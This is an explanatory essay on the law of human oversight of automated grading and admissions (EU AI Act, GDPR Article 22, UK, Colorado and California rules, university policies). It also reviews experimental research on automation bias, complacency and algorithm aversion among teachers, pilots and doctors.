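A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment that a person will make. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies.

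The Commission gives examples of these conditions. A program that calculates a weighted average of grades performs a narrow procedural task. One that checks a teacher's finished exam paper for ambiguous wording improves completed work. A program that identifies when a teacher has suddenly begun marking similar work more harshly counts as detecting a pattern, provided that a person investigates and the software changes no grades. Translating and indexing application documents counts as preparation.

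None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which broadly means using their personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about them. The European Commission gives the example of a system that assigns pupils to schools using each child's address, siblings and other characteristics. It treats this as profiling, so the system is high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Commission expects education software to profile people often, so few systems for marking, placement or admissions are likely to be exempt.

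One example in the draft seems to conflict with this rule. An invigilator sees a student repeatedly looking away during an online test and uses an AI system to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The system compares the student's keystrokes and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission says that this improves the result of a completed human activity and is therefore exempt. But the system uses personal data to evaluate one student's behaviour, which looks like profiling. The invigilator's work also isn't really complete, since the report may determine whether the student is investigated.

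Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission explains that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight. Virginia Tech's admissions model would probably be high-risk if the university were in the EU, even though staff there make every final decision. The reviewer's role may still help to show that the software does only preparatory or procedural work. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a marking system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission assesses their combined effect on the decision.

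### Who has to prevent automation bias

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty is misplaced, or at least should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but research also links the bias to workload, tiredness, training, task difficulty and whether reviewers are accountable for their decisions. The school controls most of these. For example, a provider can warn teachers about over-reliance, but their school may allow them only two minutes per essay.

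Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it should be read with Article 14, so that "competence, training and authority" and "support" include help in resisting the bias. On this reading, a school would have to deal with the causes under its control. They call the interpretation plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as a matter of notification. A company could, for example, just add a line to its manual saying that people sometimes trust software too much. They argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a provider has to find out whether its measures work. This is a reasonable reading of the article as a whole, although the specific provision requires only that reviewers be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it.

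Proving a breach would be difficult. A teacher who confirmed an unjustified fail may have trusted the program too much, or may have read the essay carefully and agreed with the program. Psychologists usually establish bias from many decisions, often in experiments, whereas a legal case may concern only one. Recreating a school's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked, including the information they received and the times recorded for their decisions. An expert could, for example, cite a log showing that the teacher had confirmed thirty grades in ninety seconds.

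Automation bias is also hard to identify when people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from recruitment. A provider says its system is fair if the selection rate for every group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but it would have passed if one more woman had been invited. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that such a small difference was not evidence of unfairness, and EU discrimination law does not oblige the reviewer to adopt the provider's threshold. Accepting the list could therefore reflect either automation bias or sound judgement. The same difficulty would arise with university admissions.

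The exemptions create another gap because Article 14 does not apply to systems outside the high-risk category, even though their users may rely on them too much. For example, an invigilator who asks software to confirm a suspicion could easily treat the result "consistent with cheating" as conclusive. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to consider automation bias before they declare a system exempt.

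Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The reference would cover all the relevant biases, including algorithm aversion, because a warning against over-reliance may lead reviewers to reject good advice. Ideally, it would apply to schools as well as providers. The most demanding version would require an experiment on each oversight arrangement, which they consider too expensive for lawmakers to impose on every high-risk system. A cheaper alternative is a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

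This is more realistic than amending the Act, particularly while most of the standards are unfinished, and it would let the requirements change as evidence improves. However, a school can't easily comply with "the state of research" if researchers disagree about what works, and Laux and Ruschemeier accept that there is considerable uncertainty. A checklist of specific items, such as a maximum number of essays per hour, would be easier to follow and enforce, but each number would need good evidence behind it.

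### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers software whether or not it uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If an organisation relies on the exception for a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

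A Court of Justice ruling in December 2023 made it harder for an institution to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been fully answerable, since the agency would not have made a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

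The same reasoning could apply to a university that buys essay scores from a testing company. If an admissions officer signs every rejection letter but almost always rejects applicants who score below 60, the company's score may count as the decision, even though the officer has the power to admit them. The argument would be weaker if the officer regularly read the applications and admitted people with low scores. It is less clear how the judgment applies when a school calculates and uses its own scores, because the case concerned two separate organisations.

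Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an institution could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22. The AI Act covers how the provider designs the system and how the school arranges oversight, whereas the court in the SCHUFA case looked at what actually determined the outcome. Article 22 also has weaknesses, because it does not specify how much a person has to contribute, and an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person did not really make a decision.

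### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

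The 2025 Act also makes it easier to use automated decisions. In most cases, organisations no longer need one of the three narrow exceptions to automate a significant decision, although strict limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health data. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

The 2020 A-level grades show why the word "meaningful" matters. That August the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported Ofqual's position that its model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers had supplied the rankings, but nobody reviewed each student's calculated grade before its release. Under the 2025 wording, a court would have to decide whether contributing to a calculation counts as meaningful involvement in the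 resulting decision. The position is clearer for a teacher who confirms proposed grades without reading the essays, because a click alone is unlikely to be meaningful involvement.

### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act, so the requirements depend largely on the state. Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, including decisions about access to education. If a decision went against someone, the deployer had to explain why, allow the person to correct wrong data and offer an appeal. The appeal had to include human review where technically feasible, unless a delay would harm the person's interests.

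Legislators tried to replace much of the law in August 2025, could not agree, and instead postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. A Colorado college should therefore check the current text before relying on any of these provisions.

California's privacy regulator took a narrower approach in rules it completed in 2025. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. In education, the rules cover admission to a programme, the award of credentials such as degrees, and suspension or expulsion. An ordinary essay grade would probably not qualify. The rules also apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.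 Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's Act require similar human review, but a system that has it is still classed as high-risk.

Where the California rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it provides a *human appeal*, which lets the person submit information to a qualified reviewer who considers it and can overturn the result. A private college could therefore let software decide first, as long as rejected applicants could appeal to a reviewer with the power to admit them. A college needs to offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal if its admissions software qualifies for a separate exception, which requires that the software work as intended and not unlawfully discriminate.

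This will have little effect on most California students, because the state's privacy law applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million. It generally doesn't cover public schools, public universities or non-profit colleges.

### University rules and software updates

Universities can set stricter rules than the law does. In Australia, the University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review the output and remain responsible for the academic judgement. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks and grades in summative assessment but permits approved AI tools for formative assessment and feedback. Biranchi Poudyal, a researcher at Charles Darwin University, compares the two policies in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, 2026).

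Sydney and the European Commission draw the same line, but with different consequences. Under the AI Act, a university may use software to propose final grades if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems, while Sydney prohibits such grades. Melbourne's policy is closer to the Act and depends more on the quality of the review. If lecturers there accept proposed marks without reading the work, the policy loses its main safeguard. Sydney avoids that risk but gives up any improvement in accuracy or consistency that a well-reviewed program might bring.

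Both policies assume that the university knows what its software does, and an update can change this. Poudyal imagines a university that approves a tool for drafting feedback. Later, an update lets the tool propose a grade, supply the reasons and upload the result once the lecturer clicks "Confirm". The product and the lecturer are the same, but the tool has moved from formative to summative work. Poudyal argues that the university should have to approve it again, and would require a fresh review after three kinds of change:

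- a tool that gave feedback begins to propose grades
- the software takes on a different role in decisions about misconduct
- a person now intervenes later in the assessment than before

An update to grading software can weaken human review in a way that is easy to miss. A university might approve a program on the understanding that lecturers see each grade before students do. If an update releases grades immediately, lecturers can still override any grade afterwards, but students may already have acted on the wrong ones.

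A change in a misconduct tool can be just as serious. Poudyal cites a 2023 study in which seven programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly labelled an average of 61.3% of the essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Poudyal acknowledges that current detectors may perform very differently, but the result is still a good reason to test an updated detector on the university's own students' writing before anyone uses its scores in a misconduct case.

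Article 25 of the AI Act makes a deployer a provider, with a provider's much heavier duties, if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A university that started using a feedback tool to set final grades could become a provider in this way. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Changes that a system makes by learning in use are exempt if the provider planned and documented them in advance.

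Academic approval would cover things a conformity assessment might not. A program can meet every technical requirement and still be unsuitable for a particular course, perhaps because it rewards a style of argument that the lecturer is teaching students to avoid. Poudyal would therefore let the academic responsible for the assessment decide. Technical and purchasing staff would supply evidence about what had changed, and students could help identify harms that staff had overlooked.

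Providers may update their software every few weeks, too often for a committee to reconsider it each time. Poudyal's proposal covers only material changes, which reduces the burden, but somebody still has to recognise them, and a provider may describe a new grading feature as a minor improvement. A university could use its purchase contract to require notice of any change to what the software recommends, and to keep new grading features switched off until the responsible academic has approved them.

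## Why reviewers stop checking

A teacher checking thirty grades proposed by a program may start by reading each essay in full. After ten sound grades, reading the eleventh essay seems less worthwhile, because it takes as long as the others and will probably just confirm the proposed grade. The teacher starts to skim and uses the time saved to plan tomorrow's lesson. By the twentieth essay, the teacher is looking at little besides the grade. If the program then fails a good essay, the teacher confirms that grade because it looks like all the others.

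Skipping checks is a hard habit to break because it saves time immediately and most of the unchecked grades are right anyway. If one is wrong, the teacher may never find out unless the student complains. In a review of automation complacency in healthcare, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe the complacency as partly "learned carelessness".

Reviewers also catch errors less often as the program improves. On average, a reviewer must read 1/((1 − a)h) essays to catch one error, where *a* is again the share of correct recommendations and *h* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The table assumes that each essay takes five minutes and that the reviewer catches 40% of the errors.

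| Share of recommendations that are correct | Essays read per error caught | Reading time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 8 | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 25 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 95% | 50 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 250 | 20 hours 50 minutes |

Researchers have run few experiments with teachers, so most of the evidence on how people respond to these odds comes from flight simulators, medicine and online tasks.

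### Complacency and automation bias

A teacher who confirms a grade without opening the essay is complacent, while one who reads the essay, thinks it deserves a pass and still confirms the program's fail shows automation bias. A school that gives teachers more time might get the complacent teacher to read the essay, but this would do little for the one who has read it and deferred to the program.

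Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought the research together and argued that the two overlap, since both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Some cases involve both complacency and bias. For example, a teacher may open an essay and skim it without taking in how good it is, so the essay has no effect on the decision.

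In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. The bias is weak when someone follows the software without consulting readily available evidence, and strong when someone follows it despite knowing of contrary evidence. They consider the weak form close to complacency and treat it as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, in their view, the person hands over a judgement they had a duty to make.

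Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. If a counsellor trusts a wrong green label when nobody at the school knows anything else about the pupil, the counsellor has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. They also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. If a school gives a teacher 200 essays to check overnight, the school's decision causes the missed errors, and a course on cognitive bias would not prevent them.

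### The flight simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people operated a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

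After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people using one whose reliability varied. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so a mediocre marking program will not necessarily keep a school's reviewers alert. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

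*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

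The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (commission errors), although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that they were wrong. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% made all six.

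By Skitka's totals, students with the aid outperformed those without it on the task as a whole. The published abstract's claim that students without the aid did better is true of the events the aid got wrong. The figures for the other twelve events are the totals minus the correct responses on the 88 routine events.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
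| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the others. A marking program could likewise improve the average while producing errors that a teacher working alone would rarely make.

Two other results complicate the usual explanation. Students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was right 94% of the time both in announcing events and in giving instructions, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. They also steered no better than the students without an aid, although one might expect better steering if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. They may have put less effort into checking the gauges without putting more into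 anything else.

Trained pilots made similar errors. In a 1992 study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist told pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

### Wrong advice in medicine

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on software that advises doctors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled estimate from a later review that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors would get 20 cases in 100 wrong without the software, they would get about 25 wrong with bad advice. In the studies that measured it, doctors gave up a correct answer for the software's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

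Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment to separate automation bias from *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift their own estimates towards a number they have seen. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

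One type of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. They counted automation bias whenever an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI helped an expert correct a wrong estimate.

The AI therefore made slightly more of these classifications wrong than it corrected, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Classifications can get worse while estimates improve because a small shift across the threshold changes the classification, while a larger shift on one side of it does not. Likewise, a small change in the score of an essay near the pass mark can decide whether it passes.

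The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it understates how often bad advice led experts to change a correct assessment. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and experts' estimates vary from one fortnight to the next, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway.

For anchoring, the researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

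reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here *I* is the expert's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the expert's final one. Suppose a teacher would give an essay 60, a program proposes 80 and the teacher settles on 70. The teacher has moved 10 marks and is still 10 away from the program's mark, so reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the teacher stayed at 60 and 1 if the teacher accepted 80. The formula ignores direction, so a teacher who overshot to 90 would score 0.75, as if they had partly accepted the advice.

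The pathologists' average was 0.51. This can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates often makes sense. Better evidence of bias is that experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

### Attitudes to AI and missed errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people who like AI check its work less carefully. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each person saw ten tables. The analysis covered the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

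A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The study did not change anyone's attitude, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

Scepticism also had an unusual advantage in this task because four of the seven figures were wrong, so even a random rejection was more likely than not to be correct. If a marking program were right 95% of the time, a sceptical teacher's extra rejections could easily do more harm than good. A school that picked only AI sceptics as reviewers might therefore get worse results than it expected.

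Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of effort. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures and so missed more errors, but made fewer false corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Requiring teachers to give a reason for each override may similarly discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, because it adds work.

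The kind of error mattered more. People caught 82% of errors like swapped digits but only 31% of those they had to understand the rules for counting emissions to catch. If teachers are similar, they will notice an incorrect total far more often than a misapplied rubric.

### Workload and time pressure

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from the past decade, with 19,774 participants. It uses "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably, so it cannot show whether a cause stops people from looking or from believing what they see. It classes only one study as education, and that study had online workers, rather than teachers, predict students' performance.

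Heavy workloads generally increased over-reliance in these studies. This fits the 1993 experiment, in which people whose only task was to monitor the system did well. But automation bias also appeared in people with a single task, both in earlier medical research that Romeo and Conti discuss and among the pathologists. The difficulty of checking may matter as much as the number of tasks. A teacher can verify a multiple-choice mark in seconds, but has to read an essay to judge whether a program was right about its argument.

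Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. In the pathology experiment, automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with a countdown and 19 of 280 without one. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in frequency. But average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, and the errors in the cases of automation bias were larger. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance.

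The timing of the pressure may explain some of this. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 40 people. Participants relied more on the AI when they had less time to decide after seeing its suggestion, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the problem beforehand. They also resisted the AI's suggestions better in spatial reasoning than in estimating a count.

### Rare and silent errors

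Earlier reviews concluded, plausibly, that a more accurate system encourages more trust and so makes over-reliance more likely. People can also miss errors that are not rare. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100. In a study of 30 doctors reading heart traces, half of the automated diagnoses were wrong. Accuracy still fell by more than half when the automated diagnosis was wrong, from about 85% to 42% for cardiology trainees and from 86% to 27% for the other doctors.

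Reviewers may find it harder to catch what the software misses than to reject a false alarm. Romeo and Conti report that people looking for objects in images had more trouble when the AI missed one than when it pointed to something that wasn't there. An invigilator, for example, can dismiss a false alarm after watching the flagged minute of an exam recording, but has to watch the whole recording to find something the software missed.

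### Experience

In the review by Romeo and Conti, expertise in the task protects reviewers most consistently, but only partially. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Inexperienced radiologists made more commission errors, while omission errors were similar at every level. More experienced staff also relied on the AI less in the pathology experiment.

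A counterexample is a 1998 study, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Perhaps they had stopped checking because their equipment had long been reliable. An experienced teacher might therefore be good at rejecting a bad grade once they open the essay, but no more likely than a new teacher to open it.

Reliance on AI advice varies with how much people know about AI, which is different from how well they know the task. In an experiment with 9,000 people identifying aircraft, those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. A short introductory course could conceivably move teachers from too much caution to too much confidence, but the experiment compared people with different backgrounds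 and did not train anyone.

### Trust and accountability

Trust partly predicts how much people rely on an AI. In a study of 223 dermatologists, it explained up to 24% of the variation in reliance. People's opinion of a specific system in a specific task also seems to matter more than how trusting they are in general. In one financial game, people who trusted the adviser in that situation followed its advice more, while those who were more trusting in general followed it less.

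People also follow software that they rate poorly. Radiologists in another study rated advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they still relied on it. The students in Skitka's study also underestimated their aid and followed it. A survey in which teachers say they distrust a marking program is therefore weak evidence that they check its grades.

There is little evidence that making reviewers responsible leads them to check more. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a more recent experiment with 93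 people choosing job candidates, stressing their responsibility did not make them check more, but warning them about possible AI errors did.

Sharing the work does not solve the problem either. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as students working alone. If a school adds a second reviewer, each may rely on the other as well as on the program.

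A school also cannot rely on reviewers to report their own lapses. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with an AI's help were associated with its misleading advice, yet all those interviewed denied that it had misled them.

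### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust software too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Disuse often follows false alarms. An invigilator who has watched fifty flagged recordings of students looking out of the window may ignore the next one, which could show a student reading from a phone.

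The term "algorithm aversion" comes from later research by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). They found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it was more accurate than a person. If a program grades about 95% of assignments correctly and a teacher about 85%, a teacher who stops using the program after one embarrassing mistake will give about 150 wrong grades in every thousand instead of 50.

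Early mistakes do not always have this effect. In one experiment, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors later but underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much. In a similar experiment, Beck and colleagues set the first three figures to be either all right or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people handled the other seven, perhaps because three examples were too few to change anyone's mind.

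People who haven't had a bad experience with an algorithm may even prefer its advice to a person's. On average, people move their own estimates only about 30% of the way towards another person's. In one study, they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's, and the pathologists relied on their AI to a similar degree.

Some people follow software only when it suits them. Romeo and Conti describe three studies that found no general automation bias. In one, participants used a performance score to help decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Among teachers with similarly low scores, they were more likely to end the contract of one with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch name. The same reviewer can thus trust the software too much for one student and too little for another, and a school that looked only at the total number of overrides would not notice.

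### When checking less is reasonable

Checking very little is not always complacent. In Skitka's study, a student who always followed the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right, more than the average student did without it. If the only choice had been to follow the aid or ignore it, following it would have been sensible.

The students could have done better, though, by using the aid as a reminder and checking each instruction before acting against the gauges and map, which were always right and took a moment to read. Teachers have a harder task, because checking an essay grade takes minutes and they may overturn a correct one. They might do better to read a sample and look closely at grades that seem odd.

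This argument depends on knowing the error rate. A teacher who has accepted grades for a month without reading the essays may have heard no complaints, but that isn't good evidence that the program is reliable. The overall rate can also hide a higher error rate for some students. Suppose a program is right 99% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for students writing in their second language. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would need to read for about 21 hours to find one error among all the essays, but only about an hour among those students' essays. It might therefore be reasonable to skip most of the other essays, but not theirs.

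A teacher who skips a check saves five minutes, but a student is harmed if the grade was wrong. Skipping the check may therefore make sense for a tired teacher and still be bad for the school, particularly when the grade determines whether the student graduates.

### What short experiments cannot show

Laboratory tasks are much shorter than a school year. Skitka's students worked for a little over an hour, the pathologists judged 20 images in each round, and Beck's workers reviewed ten tables. A program that is right 99% of the time makes about one error in a session of 100 recommendations, which is too few to measure how well one person catches them. Researchers therefore add more errors, which may keep participants more alert than a teacher who has not seen a wrong grade for months.

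Other differences could make people in experiments less careful than teachers. A student earning course credit loses nothing by choosing wrongly, while a teacher may have to face the pupil the next morning. The pressure also differs. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually face a large number of cases rather than a ten-second countdown.

Workloads also adapt to the software, which a short experiment can't reproduce. Janhonen and colleagues argue that pressure to be productive can turn a tool sold as decision support into a substitute for the clinician's decision. Something similar could happen in schools. If teachers confirm thirty grades in half the usual time, the head teacher may give them sixty, and then even those who want to read carefully no longer can.

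Months of use might also make reviewers better at catching errors. Teachers could learn that a program undervalues humour or misreads long quotations and check for those faults, at least until an update changes them. The experiments cannot show whether this learning would outweigh the growing habit of not checking. Wisconsin's decade of dropout labels might have answered that question if anyone had systematically recorded how staff responded to them.

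## What happens when teachers and tutors review machine output

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment on how teachers handle wrong grades, in which 1,339 school teachers in Greece each regraded one piece of student work. The teachers saw a checklist that marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect, along with a grade of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. About half of them, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the grade, and the others read that an algorithm had.

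### Harsh and generous grades

The suggested grade was always 5, but the work varied. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers measured what they call the *grading fairness gap*:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

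For harsh grades, the average gap was 1.39 marks when the grade supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 when it supposedly came from the AI, a difference of 0.20 marks, or 14%. The published figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for each teacher's subject, county, age, education, experience and usual generosity in grading. The adjusted difference is 0.30 marks, which is 22% of 1.39. The plausible range is 0.10 to 0.50 marks, or about 8% to 36%.

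The effect is modest. If every teacher had either left the 5 alone or corrected it to an 8, a difference of 0.30 marks would mean ten more uncorrected grades for every hundred teachers. But teachers could also choose a grade in between, so the average is not enough to work out how many did not correct the error at all.

For generous grades, the label made no clear difference. The average gap was 1.93 marks when the grade was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labelled as the AI's. After adjustment, the AI label might have made the gap between 0.63 marks smaller and 0.41 marks larger, so an effect as big as the one for harsh grades is still possible. However, the researchers report that when they analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous grades.

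Teachers' final grades were further off when the original grade was too generous, whoever had supposedly given it. The original error was 3 marks, and on average more than 1.8 marks of it remained after review. Perhaps teachers are reluctant to give anyone a 2. A school that wants accurate grades should watch for inflated ones too, even though the AI label seems to matter less for them.

No group graded the work without a suggestion, so the experiment compares bad advice from two sources but cannot show how much that advice changed the grades teachers would have given alone.

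### Why teachers might defer to a harsh AI grade

After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they themselves understood the reasons for the grade. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. In *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the experiment, Megalokonomou says people read the AI's strictness as competence.

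The paper's results do not fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and generous grades, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. Strictness may therefore have made the AI look less incompetent, which could explain why teachers deferred to it more when it was harsh than when it was generous, but not why they deferred to it more than to a colleague they rated higher. The researchers also suggest that teachers see algorithms as following fixed rules. If so, a teacher might have assumed the AI had a reason for the low grade that the checklist did not show.

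The order of the questions also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a teacher who had just left a harsh grade in place might rate the AI highly to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues accept that their analysis of causes is only suggestive.

The same teachers were wary of AI grading in general. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for whether it was ethical. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou's conclusion that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". That conclusion is based on the group's average opinion and average behaviour, so it does not establish whether the most distrustful teachers were more careful than the rest. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, however, AI sceptics did catch more errors.

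The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. The researchers detected no effect among older teachers, science teachers or those with less education or technical confidence. Monash Business School calls this difference one of the most striking findings, but the researchers are more cautious because the ranges for some groups overlap, so schools have little reason yet to choose reviewers by age or degree.

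The checklist also made the task much easier than ordinary marking. Teachers who have to judge an essay's argument without one might rely more on the AI because they are unsure, or more on their own reading because they have no other way to decide. The survey took about seven minutes, so nobody had time to learn how reliable the AI was or to get bored with checking it.

### When teachers do not know the source

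Two smaller studies hid where the advice came from. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received a written comment from an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model on a learning goal for mathematics. The trainees guessed the source, rated the comment and revised the learning goal. They correctly identified only 36% of the AI's comments, about the rate expected from random guessing among three sources, and based their guesses on the comments' length rather than their quality.

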